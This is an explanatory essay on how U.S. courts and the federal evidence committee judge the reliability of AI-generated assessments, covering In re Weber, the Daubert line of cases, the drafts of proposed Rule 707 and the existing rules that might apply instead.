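# Reliability standards for AI-generated assessments in court and agency decisions

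## How courts test expert opinion, and where AI assessments enter

An AI-generated assessment is a conclusion, rating, estimate or summary that an AI system produces and that somebody uses to help decide a case. The system is now usually a language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and generates text in response to written requests. Lawyers, judges and officials can ask it for a valuation, a reading of a contract, a summary of an asylum claim, or a yes or no on a grant. Before the answer affects anyone's rights, somebody has to decide how much proof of its reliability to require. American courts have long heard expert witnesses, so they already have tests for conclusions that a layperson cannot easily check. Most of the argument about AI assessments starts from those tests.

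In *In re Weber* (2024), the Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, New York, had to decide whether a trustee, Susan Weber, had harmed her nephew by keeping a vacation property in the Bahamas in his trust until 2022. The nephew's expert witness, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have earned if it had sold the property in 2004 and put $250,000 into a Vanguard index fund. He cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that runs on a language model, but on the stand he could not recall his prompt, name Copilot's sources, or explain how it arrives at a figure. So Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot, on a court computer, what $250,000 in that fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021, and got $949,070.97. Two other court computers returned $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000 for the same question.

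Those answers lie within about 0.3 percent of one another, and Schopf conceded that the differences were not large, but it troubled him that there were any. The Copilot episode did not decide the case, because Schopf had already found no breach of duty and had rejected Ranson's figures for reasons unrelated to AI. Ranson used a start date more than three years too early, apparently ignored taxes and fund fees, and, because of the cost, skipped the analysis that he himself called the industry standard. Schopf then went further than he needed to and announced a requirement for later cases. A lawyer who wants to introduce AI-generated evidence must disclose the use of AI, and the court should hold a reliability hearing before admitting the evidence.

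### Four routes into a decision

Ranson used Copilot to support his own opinion, and an expert who does that is accountable for the tool. In federal court, the judge would examine his reliance on it under Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, as Judge Jesse Furman (2026) explains in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Furman chairs that committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules.

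A party can also offer the AI output without an expert. Furman gives the example of a facial recognition result introduced by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. The party may also file the output with a certificate and call no witness. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to output offered in these ways, since its text covers witnesses, and the committee has been drafting proposed Rule 707 to cover it.

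A judge may also consult a language model in chambers, perhaps to ask what a phrase in an insurance policy ordinarily means. This output has no proponent (the party that offers a piece of evidence and must show that the court may admit it), so nobody has the burden of proving it reliable, and the parties may never learn that it exists. Schopf's own queries came close to this, although he used them to test Copilot rather than to value the trust, and he printed the question and the answers in his opinion, where both sides could read them.

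Finally, a government agency may adopt a model's rating or summary as its own finding. The standard then comes more from administrative law than from Rule 702.

### Why courts screen opinions

Most witnesses may testify only to what they perceived and to the everyday inferences that follow. The committee notes to Rule 701, which governs lay opinion (U.S. Code, 2023), give an example from a Tennessee case. A lay witness with relevant experience may testify that a substance looked like blood, but only an expert may testify that bruising around the eyes indicates skull trauma. Experts may also give opinions about events they never saw.

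In *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that expert witnesses have more latitude to offer opinions than other witnesses because their opinions are assumed to rest on the knowledge and experience of their discipline. The judge, as gatekeeper, checks that assumption before the jury hears the opinion. Jurors need the expert because they lack specialized knowledge, so they may not notice that a method is poor or that a conclusion goes further than the method can support. A party that offers an AI assessment in place of an expert's opinion asks jurors to trust the assessment in the same way.

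### From Frye to Rule 702

The oldest of the modern tests comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court in Washington refused to admit the results of an early lie detector based on blood pressure. The court asked whether the method had general acceptance, meaning that the relevant scientific community agreed it works. Under *Frye*, the judge has to find out what the field thinks of a method but does not have to evaluate the science herself.

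New York still follows *Frye*, and *In re Weber* shows what evidence the test can require. Ranson insisted that fiduciary professionals generally accept Copilot and similar tools for drafting expert reports, but he could not name a publication that supported him. The Surrogate's Court contrasted this with *People v. Wakefield* (2022), in which New York's highest court had approved AI-assisted software for analyzing DNA. The trial court in that case had held a full hearing, where experts explained the mathematical formulas and cited peer-reviewed articles. Schopf also observed that AI's growing role in everyday life does not make its results admissible. This seems right, and it matters more as use spreads, because a profession can adopt a tool for its speed even if no one has established that it gives correct answers on the task at hand.

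Federal courts left *Frye* behind in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit by families who blamed an anti-nausea drug for birth defects. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 had displaced the general acceptance test and that trial judges must themselves ensure that scientific testimony is reliable. It suggested some things to look at, which the notes in the U.S. Code count as five:

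- Testability: whether anyone can challenge the theory or technique in some objective way, or must accept it as the expert's subjective judgment.
- Peer review: whether other specialists have had the chance to examine the method, usually through publication.
- Error rate: how often the method gives a wrong conclusion, whether from a known record or as an estimate of its potential for error.
- Controlling standards: whether rules fix how a practitioner carries out the technique, and whether anyone maintains them.
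- General acceptance: the old *Frye* question, now one consideration among several.

The list is neither complete nor binding, and a court can admit an opinion whose method fails one item. Ranson's use of Copilot would have done poorly on all five. Nobody could rerun his query without the prompt (the written request, with any attached documents, that a language model answers), and the record contained no evidence about Copilot's reliability in general or on this kind of calculation.

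Two later cases addressed questions *Daubert* had left open. In the first, *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the plaintiff had small-cell lung cancer and blamed his exposure at work to chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied on four studies of workers. Two found an increase in lung cancer but did not suggest a link to PCBs, another concerned a particular type of mineral oil, and the fourth involved workers who had also been exposed to numerous other potential carcinogens. The trial judge excluded the experts' testimony, and the Supreme Court found no abuse of discretion. It held that judges do not have to admit an opinion connected to the data only by the "ipse dixit of the expert" (his bare assertion). *Daubert* had directed judges to examine an expert's methods, not his conclusions. After *Joiner*, they may also ask whether the gap between the data and the opinion is too wide.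 An expert who gave a language model reliable records, but can say only that the model produced this answer, has to explain the same kind of gap.

*Joiner* also held that a higher court may reverse a ruling on expert evidence only for abuse of discretion, a forgiving standard. Two trial judges can therefore reach opposite rulings on the same method and both be upheld on appeal, so a method may go a long time without any general ruling on whether it is good enough.

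In *Kumho Tire*, an appeals court thought *Daubert* did not apply to expert testimony based on experience rather than science. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that gatekeeping covers all expert testimony and that the judge may use whichever *Daubert* factors are reasonable measures of reliability in the case. A tire had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger, and the family's expert, Dennis Carlson, proposed to testify that a defect had caused it. He reasoned by elimination, concluding that a tire was defective if it showed fewer than two of four physical signs of misuse and nothing suggested a less common cause. But this tire's tread had worn away completely in places, and it had at least two badly repaired punctures. Carlson admitted that the tire showed all four signs to some degree, though he dismissed each as insignificant.

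The Court also narrowed what the expert has to show. Carlson had to be able to determine reliably why this tire had failed, and it did not much matter whether inspecting tires by sight and touch is a sound practice in general. The same point applies to language models, since one with a good average score on broad examinations may still be unable to value a particular kind of property or read a particular kind of medical file.

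Rule 702, as amended on December 1, 2023, combines these holdings. The proponent must show the court that, "more likely than not," the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. This standard means just over even odds. It applies to the opinion's reliability, and the proponent does not have to prove at this stage that the opinion is correct.

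That burden existed before 2023, but the committee wrote it into the rule that year because many courts had been letting juries decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied the method properly. In its note, the committee calls that practice an incorrect application of the rule and tells judges to obtain, where possible, an estimate of the error rate before they admit forensic testimony. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, recalls in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that before the amendment, Eric Lander, who co-chaired a forensic science project for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule as a pretext for a long note on forensic reliability. Capra told him that it could not, because notes exist to explain real changes to the text.

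### Admissibility, weight and authenticity

Admissibility is whether the judge or jury may consider a piece of evidence, and weight is how much they believe it. The 2023 note illustrates the difference with an expert who has not read every study on her subject. If she still has a sufficient basis for her opinion, the gap in her reading goes to weight, and the other side can raise it in cross-examination. If her basis is insufficient, the jury should not hear her opinion.

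The difference matters less when a judge sits without a jury. Schopf admitted both of Ranson's reports over objection and then gave the damages calculations no credit, so his comments on them were a ruling on weight. His demand for a hearing before admission applies to future evidence. In a jury trial, the order matters much more, and so does a limit mentioned only in passing in the 2023 note, which is that the amendment does not require a judge to make any finding of reliability when nobody objects. A lawyer who does not know that a language model produced a figure has little reason to object to it on that ground, so Schopf's disclosure duty serves a practical purpose.

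Authenticity is separate from reliability. Evidence is authentic if it is what its proponent claims it is, and the proponent needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is genuine. A screenshot of Copilot's answer to Schopf would easily meet that standard, but the dollar figure in it could still be wrong. Furman makes the same point about the certificates that let a party introduce computer output without a live witness, which show where the output came from but not whether it is accurate. An AI assessment that everybody acknowledges as such raises the reliability problem, unlike a deepfake (a fabricated recording or image that passes for a real one), which raises the authenticity problem.

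### How a language model produces an answer

Developers train a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a very large body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Mikros (2025) writes in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* that models have billions or even trillions of these numbers and come to encode grammar, meaning and patterns of discourse. Developers usually add further training that rewards helpful or correct answers, but nobody writes rules for tasks such as valuing a house or assessing a claim.

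When a user submits a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks one token. It appends that token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next. The picking step is called sampling, because the software usually draws at random according to the probabilities instead of always taking the front-runner. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

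p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that at temperature 1 three candidate tokens have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. At temperature 0.5 they become roughly 66, 24 and 11 percent, and at temperature 2 roughly 42, 32 and 26 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the top candidate's probability approaches 100 percent. Even then, the output can change from run to run, because small rounding differences in the hardware may change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and the company may have updated the model since the last query. A chatbot that searches the web may also retrieve different pages.

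Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a different token sampled early in an answer can change the rest of it. Many current systems work through a problem at length before answering, or write and run a short computer program to do the arithmetic, which makes the calculations far more reliable. The system must still choose which inputs to use, and Schopf's question did not specify whether to reinvest dividends, which class of the fund's shares to assume, or whether to deduct fees.

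Unlike a language model, a calculator follows a fixed procedure that its makers can verify, and the same keys give the same result. A breath-test machine is more like a language model because it can be wrong, but it measures one physical quantity, and a technician can check it with a sample of known alcohol concentration. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group that opposed proposed Rule 707, notes that the draft excluded "simple scientific instruments" of this sort. A language model will answer almost any question, and a good record on one type of question may not carry over to another. Its prose may also be just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

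Asking the model about itself does not help much either. When Schopf asked Copilot whether it was reliable, it replied "you bet" and added that users should consult experts on critical issues. He took that advice as a sign that Copilot's developers see a need for human supervision. They may, but the model generated the reply by the same process as the dollar figures, so it is poor evidence for or against Copilot's reliability.

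Much of the later argument depends on three measurable properties. Repeatability is whether the same system gives the same answer when asked the identical question again. Framing sensitivity is a change in the answer caused by wording, order or presentation when the relevant facts are the same. Calibrating a breath-test machine means adjusting it against a known sample, but a language model's calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers it gives at 80 percent confidence are right.

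## The view that AI assessments should meet the expert-testimony standard

Rule 702 governs the testimony of expert witnesses, so a party with an AI assessment can try to avoid the rule by presenting it without an expert. Suppose a prosecutor wants to prove that a defendant led a drug ring. A detective loads thousands of seized messages into an AI tool and prints a chart that puts the defendant at the center of the network. If a human analyst had read the messages and drawn that chart, the prosecutor would have to show that she had enough data and a reliable method. But the detective gives no opinion of his own and testifies only that he ran the tool and got this chart, so the judge may let the jury see it without asking how often the tool is wrong.

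Supporters of proposed federal Rule 707 think a conclusion should face the same test whether it comes from an analyst or a program. In its draft note to the rule, which Furman reproduces in his report, the evidence committee writes that "it cannot be that a proponent can evade" Rule 702 by using a program instead of an analyst. Most of the committee's worries about AI output apply to human experts too. Someone may use a method for a purpose its makers never intended, the analysis may be mistaken or incomplete, and the data may be inaccurate or biased. But a lawyer can question a human expert about these problems on the stand, while an AI system's errors may be hidden in the program where neither the lawyer nor the jury can find them.

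CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help create his report. Rule 702 already covers an expert like him, and the other side can question him. The client would have avoided both the rule and the questioning if it had been able to file ChatGPT's answer without him.

### Copying a phone and interpreting it

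Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has helped with Rule 707 from the beginning. In her 2017 article *Machine Testimony*, she argued that some machine output resembles human testimony because its value depends on whether its source is credible. Courts use cross-examination and the hearsay rule to address the risk that a person is lying, mistaken or unclear. Roth called the equivalent risks for machines "black box dangers," in which human or machine errors make a program's output false by design, unclear or analytically unsound. She proposed safeguards including access to the program before trial, reliability requirements, and ways to challenge its credibility in court.

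Some critics fear that Rule 707 would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert. Roth replied in a February 2026 letter that "the status quo already allows this," as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. At the committee's May meeting, she added that a judge could currently admit an analytical conclusion from phone software through a lay witness with no Rule 702 scrutiny, which she called untenable.

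Nicole Owens, the Federal Public Defender for Idaho, used the same kind of software to show where a rule should apply. Police often extract the contents of a phone with tools made by Cellebrite. According to the draft minutes attached to Furman's report, Owens accepted that an extraction that only copies the phone's contents may not need an expert. But if someone then uses an AI tool to identify patterns or infer relationships in those contents, she thinks the result is an opinion and the court should treat it as one. Roth agreed and gave the example of software that picks out key contacts.

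This seems like a sensible place to draw the line. An examiner can compare a copied message with the original on the phone, and anyone can see whether they match. The phone has no record of who the key contact is, so an analyst has to decide what counts as a relationship and how much weight to give a late-night call or a deleted thread. Two competent analysts could disagree about that.

The line is harder to apply to language models, because the same model can do both jobs in one answer. A model asked for the termination clause in a contract should return text that a reader can check against the original, but if it is also asked whether the clause covers a late delivery, it gives an interpretation. Summarizing looks like extraction but is often closer to interpretation. A summary of an asylum claim leaves out most of the claim, and the missing detail may be the one that explains an apparent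 contradiction.

It is less clear how often parties offer this kind of evidence without an expert. Owens said that federal defenders are already seeing it, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that it is happening now, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department's representative called the problem "anticipatory". The disagreement is odd because the defenders and the department are often on opposite sides of the same prosecutions. They may disagree partly because undisclosed AI output draws no objection, and without an objection there is usually no ruling to count.

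### From the published draft to the redraft

The committee considered adding a section to Rule 702 but decided against it, because it had amended that rule only in 2023 and a passage about machines would have fit poorly in a rule that covers every kind of expert. Instead, it drafted a separate rule, published in August 2025. Under the draft, if a party offers "machine-generated" evidence without an expert, and the evidence would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it, the evidence must meet the four requirements of Rule 702. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

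The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, 27 opposed it, and the other two presumably took no clear side. A bare majority therefore wanted some rule of this kind. Many of the complaints concerned scope. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad because it could cover faxes and emails, and some found the exemption for simple instruments vague.

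Capra, the committee's reporter, rewrote the rule in response, and the committee discussed his redraft on May 7, 2026. The main changes were these:

| | Published in August 2025 | Redrafted in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of "artificial intelligence", as a federal statute defines it |
| What it exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court may judicially notice |
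| Reliability test | A cross-reference to Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out |
| Expert | No express requirement | Ordinarily necessary to establish admissibility |
| Notice to the other side | Only in the committee note | A condition of admission |

The four requirements are helpfulness, sufficient facts or data, reliable methods and reliable application. If a lender in a bankruptcy case filed a language model's valuation of the debtor's house and called no appraiser, the lender would have to show that the model had enough information about the house and the local market, that asking the model is a reliable way to value houses, and that the model used the information properly in this case.

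The redraft of Rule 707 leaves out the phrase "more likely than not", which the committee added to Rule 702 in 2023, though the draft note says the same standard applies. The committee has also proposed amending Rule 104(a) to make that standard the default for preliminary questions of fact across the evidence rules. If that amendment failed, Rule 707 would depend on its note for the standard, which is the point that caused trouble under Rule 702, so it would be safer to write the phrase into the rule.

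Some commenters wanted AI evidence to have its own requirements, separate from Rule 702. Capra objected that the same output would then face one test when an expert relied on it and another when a party filed it without an expert. Lawyers would choose the easier test. This is a strong reason to use the same standard in both situations, but it doesn't show that Rule 702's standard is right for either.

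#### Which systems count as AI

The definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." A house valuation is a prediction, and a yes or no on a grant is a recommendation or a decision. A summary or a reading of a contract fits less obviously. The best argument for including them is that the definition covers any system that can make predictions or recommendations, as a language model can, whatever it produced in the case at hand.

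That reading would also cover a model that merely copied out a clause. The rule's other condition would then exclude it, because copying would not be expert testimony if a person did it. Whether the rule applies therefore depends less on the definition than on whether a human who reached the same conclusion would need to be an expert. Roth's suggestion for the published draft would have had a similar effect. According to Law360, she suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions."

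#### Facts that need no proof

Judicial notice lets a court accept a fact without evidence when nobody could reasonably dispute it. Capra gave the example of a distance on Google Maps, which courts already accept this way. The Justice Department's representative thought judicial notice was too subjective to be a dependable exemption. Roth expected some uncertainty until courts settled which technologies qualify.

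The wording of the exemption could cause more trouble than either of them suggested. The redrafted rule exempts *facts* that a court may judicially notice, but under the draft note, the exemption applies when the reliability of an AI *process* can be judicially noticed. A court that notices a single fact, such as a distance, accepts only that fact, whereas noticing that a process is reliable arguably exempts all of its outputs from the rule. That would be a mistake for a language model, because its reliability varies with the task.

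#### Notice

The notice provision makes AI evidence admissible only if the proponent gives the other side reasonable warning, so that it has a fair chance to respond. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not realize before trial that she will need an expert.

Judge Schopf's disclosure requirement in *In re Weber* is stricter than the redraft in one way, because it requires lawyers to say that evidence is AI-generated. The redraft requires notice of "the intent to offer the evidence", and a lawyer could argue that listing a valuation among the exhibits satisfies this even if the valuation doesn't mention a language model. That reading conflicts with the provision's purpose, since nobody can prepare to challenge a model without knowing that one was used. Adding a few words to the rule would resolve the ambiguity.

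Schopf's requirement also covers AI-generated evidence that comes in through an expert, as Ranson's Copilot calculations did. Rule 707 would have applied to those calculations only if the nephew's lawyers had submitted them without expert testimony.

### Whether an expert must explain the system

Commenters disagreed most sharply over whether courts should ever admit AI output without an expert to vouch for it. Some thought an expert should always be required, while others thought a party could prove reliability in other ways, such as unbiased validation tests, which score a system on cases with known answers. A few suggested that future systems might validate themselves, which would soon make an expert-only rule out of date.

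Capra gave the committee a choice of three versions:

- Version One would require an expert to establish reliability before the judge could admit the output, but not at the trial itself.
- Version Two would ordinarily require that expert, but in exceptional circumstances would let the judge rely on other proof.
- Version Three would require an expert both to get the output admitted and at trial, so that the other side had a witness to cross-examine.

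Version Three would add little to existing law, because it would require a testifying expert for every AI assessment, and Rule 702 would then cover them all. Committee members preferred Version Two, which became the redraft. Capra called Version Two a middle ground and expected that experts might become less necessary for some kinds of output as the technology develops.

In practice, Version Two may be close to Version One. The draft note says that a party will "ordinarily" be unable to meet the reliability standards without an expert, and the only alternative proof it describes is convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low rate of error. A lender with only a printed valuation would fail under either version. The two versions would differ when good independent studies already exist and an expert would do little more than present them to the judge. In that situation, Version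 One's stricter requirement would seem to add little.

Roth noticed another flexible term in the redraft, which says that the proponent must "provide" an expert. She took the word to be deliberate, since parties already submit experts' conclusions by affidavit in admissibility hearings. If she is right, the expert need not always appear in person.

#### At trial

An expert could therefore persuade the judge to admit an assessment and never appear before the jury. The committee acknowledges in its note that nobody can cross-examine an AI system and that its output may be harder to attack than a person's opinion. It suggests that the opponent use reports, data or her own expert, or show that the system has given inconsistent answers. Looking for inconsistent answers suits language models well, since anyone with access to the same model can ask the question again, as Schopf did with Copilot.

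The committee also suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it. That is good advice, but it doesn't help jurors decide whether the valuation in front of them is reliable. Version Three would have dealt with this problem more directly, which is a real drawback of preferring Version Two. When an assessment is central to a case, a judge might reasonably want the expert in the courtroom even if the rule doesn't require it.

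### What a judge would check

The draft note lists five things a judge would usually consider under Rule 707. The committee seems to have written the list mainly with trained classifiers such as facial recognition in mind, and some of it must be adapted for language models. The lender's house valuation is a useful test of how the list applies to them.

The judge should consider whether the inputs are good enough to support the output, including whether the training data represent the population in the case. For facial recognition, this means asking whether the developer trained the system on enough faces like the defendant's. If a lender used a commercial language model to value a three-bedroom house in Ohio, the judge would find it much harder to say whether the very large collection of text used to train the model "represents" that house, and developers generally don't publish their training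 data in enough detail to find out. The judge would do better to concentrate on what the lender gave the model. If the prompt contained no recent sales from the neighborhood and the model did not look any up, the valuation has little support, however good the training was.

The judge should ask whether anyone has tested the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case. This follows *Kumho Tire*, which tied reliability to the task at hand. A useful test would have the same model, given the same kind of prompt, value comparable houses whose sale prices it had not already seen.

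The judge should find out what the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Either should be enough, because requiring reproduction would exclude many good language-model outputs. To allow an audit, the lender can save the exact prompt, the attached documents, the model's name and version, the date and the full answer. This takes almost no effort, and it would have spared Ranson some of his difficulty on the stand.

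**Independent evaluation.** The judge should consider whether anyone other than the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party and independent researchers can access it, for example through research licenses. A well-known chatbot does fairly well here, since the debtor can open an account and try it herself, at least until the company retires that version. A specialized valuation product does worse if its maker sells it only to lenders. It may run on the same underlying model, but with instructions and data that no outsider has seen.

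The opposing party should learn enough about how and why the process works, including the kind of information a human expert would have to disclose. An expert in a federal civil case generally has to disclose her opinions, the reasons for them and the facts she considered. The lender would similarly disclose the prompt, the documents and the complete answer.

The lender should also have to disclose how many times it ran the prompt. A party that runs the same prompt twenty times can file only the most favorable answer, which will look no different from an honest first attempt. This would hardly have mattered in *Weber*, because Copilot's answers to Schopf were so close together. If the answers varied more, a party could largely determine the result by choosing which one to file. The draft list does not expressly mention repeated attempts, though a judge could ask about them under the headings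 of records or disclosure.

### Systems that nobody can explain

Language models face a more basic difficulty under the draft. According to the note, an AI process can develop in such a way that nobody can explain how it reached a result, "because the machine has developed the ability to program itself." This isn't quite how language models work, but the court faces the same practical problem, because even the developer usually can't trace why the model valued the house at $410,000 rather than $380,000. The note says that if nobody can explain the process, the judge should in most cases find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable.

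Read alone, that sentence would exclude nearly every assessment by a language model. But the committee adds that the proponent can overcome the problem by showing through an expert how the developer trained the system and by establishing, for example with validation studies, that the process has a low error rate. In the note, the committee compares this to the treatment of experts who rely on experience. They may be unable to break their judgment into steps, but they still have to explain why their experience is a sufficient basis for it and how they applied that experience to the facts.

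The comparison with human experts is helpful up to a point. An experienced appraiser can describe similar houses she has valued and say which features made her lower the price. A language model will also give reasons if asked, and it may be useful to check them against the documents. But a plausible account of the comparable sales does not establish that the model used those sales to reach its number. The test of reliable "principles and methods" for this kind of system therefore depends mostly on its record on similar cases, and much less on any explanation of how it works.

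The two passages about experts are also hard to reconcile. The first allows that good tests and studies might suffice without an expert, but the second requires the proponent of an unexplainable system to show through an expert how its developer trained it. Language models are unexplainable in the relevant sense, so a strict judge could conclude that the exception in Version Two is never available for them. The requirement might also be hard to meet, since the people who know most about the training work for the developer and may not want to testify in someone else's bankruptcy case. An outside expert could describe the general process and report the test results. That ought to be enough if the tests are good, and it would help if the committee said so.

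### Where the proposal stands

The proposal has moved slowly. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that the evidence committee voted 8–1 in the spring of 2025 to seek public comment. The Standing Committee, which supervises the judiciary's rule-drafting committees, agreed on June 10. *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the evidence committee's leaders had said they would benefit from hearing from outsiders, including people in the technology industry. Furman later wrote that publication created no presumption that the rule would go forward.

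The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules scheduled two public hearings for January 2026, according to its agenda book, *May 7, 2026 Meeting* (2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers was among the organizations that favored a rule. In its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, the College reasoned, much as the committee had, that AI output often functions like expert testimony and so should meet standards as demanding as *Daubert*'s.

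By May 2026 the redraft differed so much from the published text that everyone on the committee agreed it would need a second round of public comment. Members held off because they wanted technical experts to advise on the definition of AI and wanted to learn more about how a party could prove that an AI conclusion is reliable. The whole rule depends on the answer to that second question, which they were still asking after three years of work. In June the Standing Committee returned the proposal for revision and further study (Proskauer, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The evidence committee planned to take it up at a mini-conference in the fall, along with a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which addresses the separate problem of fabricated evidence.

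The conference was to hear from AI specialists and from lawyers who handle civil and criminal cases. LCJ, which represents corporations and defense lawyers in debates over court rules, gives the date as October 2026 in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, and says the purpose is to decide whether the two rules are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. Supporters of Rule 707 have reason for pessimism. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, amid worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

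Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect, so no earlier than the second half of 2029. Language models will have changed a great deal by then, which favors a rule that requires evidence of reliability over one that describes particular technologies.

Rule 707 would also apply only to evidence that parties offer in federal court. It would not bind state courts, although many model their evidence rules on the federal ones, and it would not cover a judge's private queries or an agency's internal use of a model. Judges don't have to wait for the rule, as Schopf's disclosure requirement shows. But other trial judges are free to disagree with him, so what a lawyer has to prove about a language model may vary from court to court.

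## The view that existing rules suffice, and the hearsay alternative

The Justice Department thinks federal judges can handle AI assessments under the existing rules, without the proposed Rule 707. In a February 2026 letter, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reprinted in its agenda book, the department called the proposal "a technology-centered solution in search of a problem." It said supporters had produced only a handful of anecdotal cases and some academic papers, and that judges should work through disputes about machine output as they come up.

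The other prominent opponents mostly want a different rule. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), asked for a stricter one. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' trial lawyers, wrote in *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) that a rule on machine learning may be necessary, but that this draft covered far too much. LCJ, which usually opposes the plaintiffs' lawyers, wanted courts to admit machine opinions only through an expert by default. The American Board of Trial Advocates did call the rule premature and said that parties don't often offer AI output without an expert. (The better-known American Bar Association does not appear among the commenters in Capra's summary.)

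Twenty-seven comments opposed Rule 707, but Capra found that only a few commenters thought existing rules were sufficient. He took their argument seriously because the Justice Department was one of them. Of the commenters who discussed timing, 24 wanted a rule now and 12 thought it was too early.

### A chatbot names the culprit

Suppose a detective investigating a burglary gives a chatbot witness statements, phone records and the names of four suspects, and asks who did it. The chatbot names the defendant. At trial, the detective repeats that answer to the jury, and the prosecutor calls no witness who knows how the chatbot works or how often it is right. Most people would expect the judge to stop this, but it is hard to say which rule requires her to.

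The Justice Department points out that courts routinely hear objections under Rule 701 that a lay witness's testimony needs specialized knowledge. A judge who agreed with such an objection would tell the prosecutor to call an expert or drop the testimony. The Department also sees a paradox in proposed Rule 707, because it would apply only to output that needs an expert, which Rule 702 already covers.

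That would be a sensible ruling, but the text of the rules doesn't clearly support it, because the detective only reports what he saw on his screen, as with the chart of the drug ring. The department's paradox holds only if Rule 702 applies to a conclusion regardless of who or what reached it. Nicole Owens, the federal defender, reads the rule as covering only expert witnesses, which seems closer to the text.

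Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system with evidence that it "produces an accurate result." The rule helps the defendant less than its wording suggests, because the judge asks only whether a reasonable juror could find the result accurate. That test is easier to satisfy than the "more likely than not" standard of Rule 702.

*United States v. Gafford* (2025), a mail theft case, shows how little evidence can be enough to lay a foundation. A woman mailed an Apple AirTag to her own home and tracked it to the defendant's address. She couldn't explain how an AirTag works, but she had tested one by mailing it to her brother. The appeals court held that this was a sufficient foundation. One successful test is reasonable evidence that a tracking device works, because it does the same job every time. A detective who testified that his chatbot had correctly solved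 one earlier burglary might meet the same standard, even though that success would give the jury almost no reason to trust the chatbot's answer about this burglary.

Some judges apply the provision more strictly. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug trafficking case, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of intercepted messages from Sky ECC, an encrypted phone service. The defense said AI had probably helped to create the spreadsheets, and the government had only a generic certificate describing where the files came from. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without a further showing that they were accurate. This is probably the best recent example for the department's side, because an existing rule kept out doubtful evidence. Capra thinks the judge may have erred by treating a reliability question as one of authenticity. Even if the result was right, another judge could follow *Gafford*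 and admit similar evidence.

Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar, argues that Rule 901(b)(9) doesn't belong among the authenticity rules, but *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* recounts Capra's warning that repealing it might disrupt the authentication of simple machine evidence. Thomas Allman, a lawyer who testified at the hearings, would instead amend the provision to require a specific account of how the AI reached its conclusion. But a thin account might be enough unless the amendment also raised the standard of proof.

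**Rule 403** lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. But federal appeals courts have told judges to measure probative value by assuming that the jury will believe the evidence. In *Rainey v. Conerly* (1992), a trial judge excluded a prisoner's written account of a fight with a guard because its date looked suspicious, and the appeals court held that this was an error. Under that approach, the chatbot's answer has very high probative value because, if correct, it identifies the burglar.

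Capra concludes that Rule 403 is the wrong rule for reliability problems. He may go slightly too far, because he concentrates on prejudice and confusion, and the rule also covers misleading the jury. That danger seems to arise when jurors mistake an AI's fluent guess for an expert's finding. Still, the rule favors admission, and a judge who used it to exclude such evidence would be going against the case law.

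**Rule 611(a)** gives judges control over how parties question witnesses and present evidence. The Justice Department was the only commenter to suggest using it against unreliable AI output. Capra had once collected every reported use of this power for the committee and found 25 kinds of order, from letting jurors ask questions to realigning the parties, but none that excluded evidence because it was unreliable.

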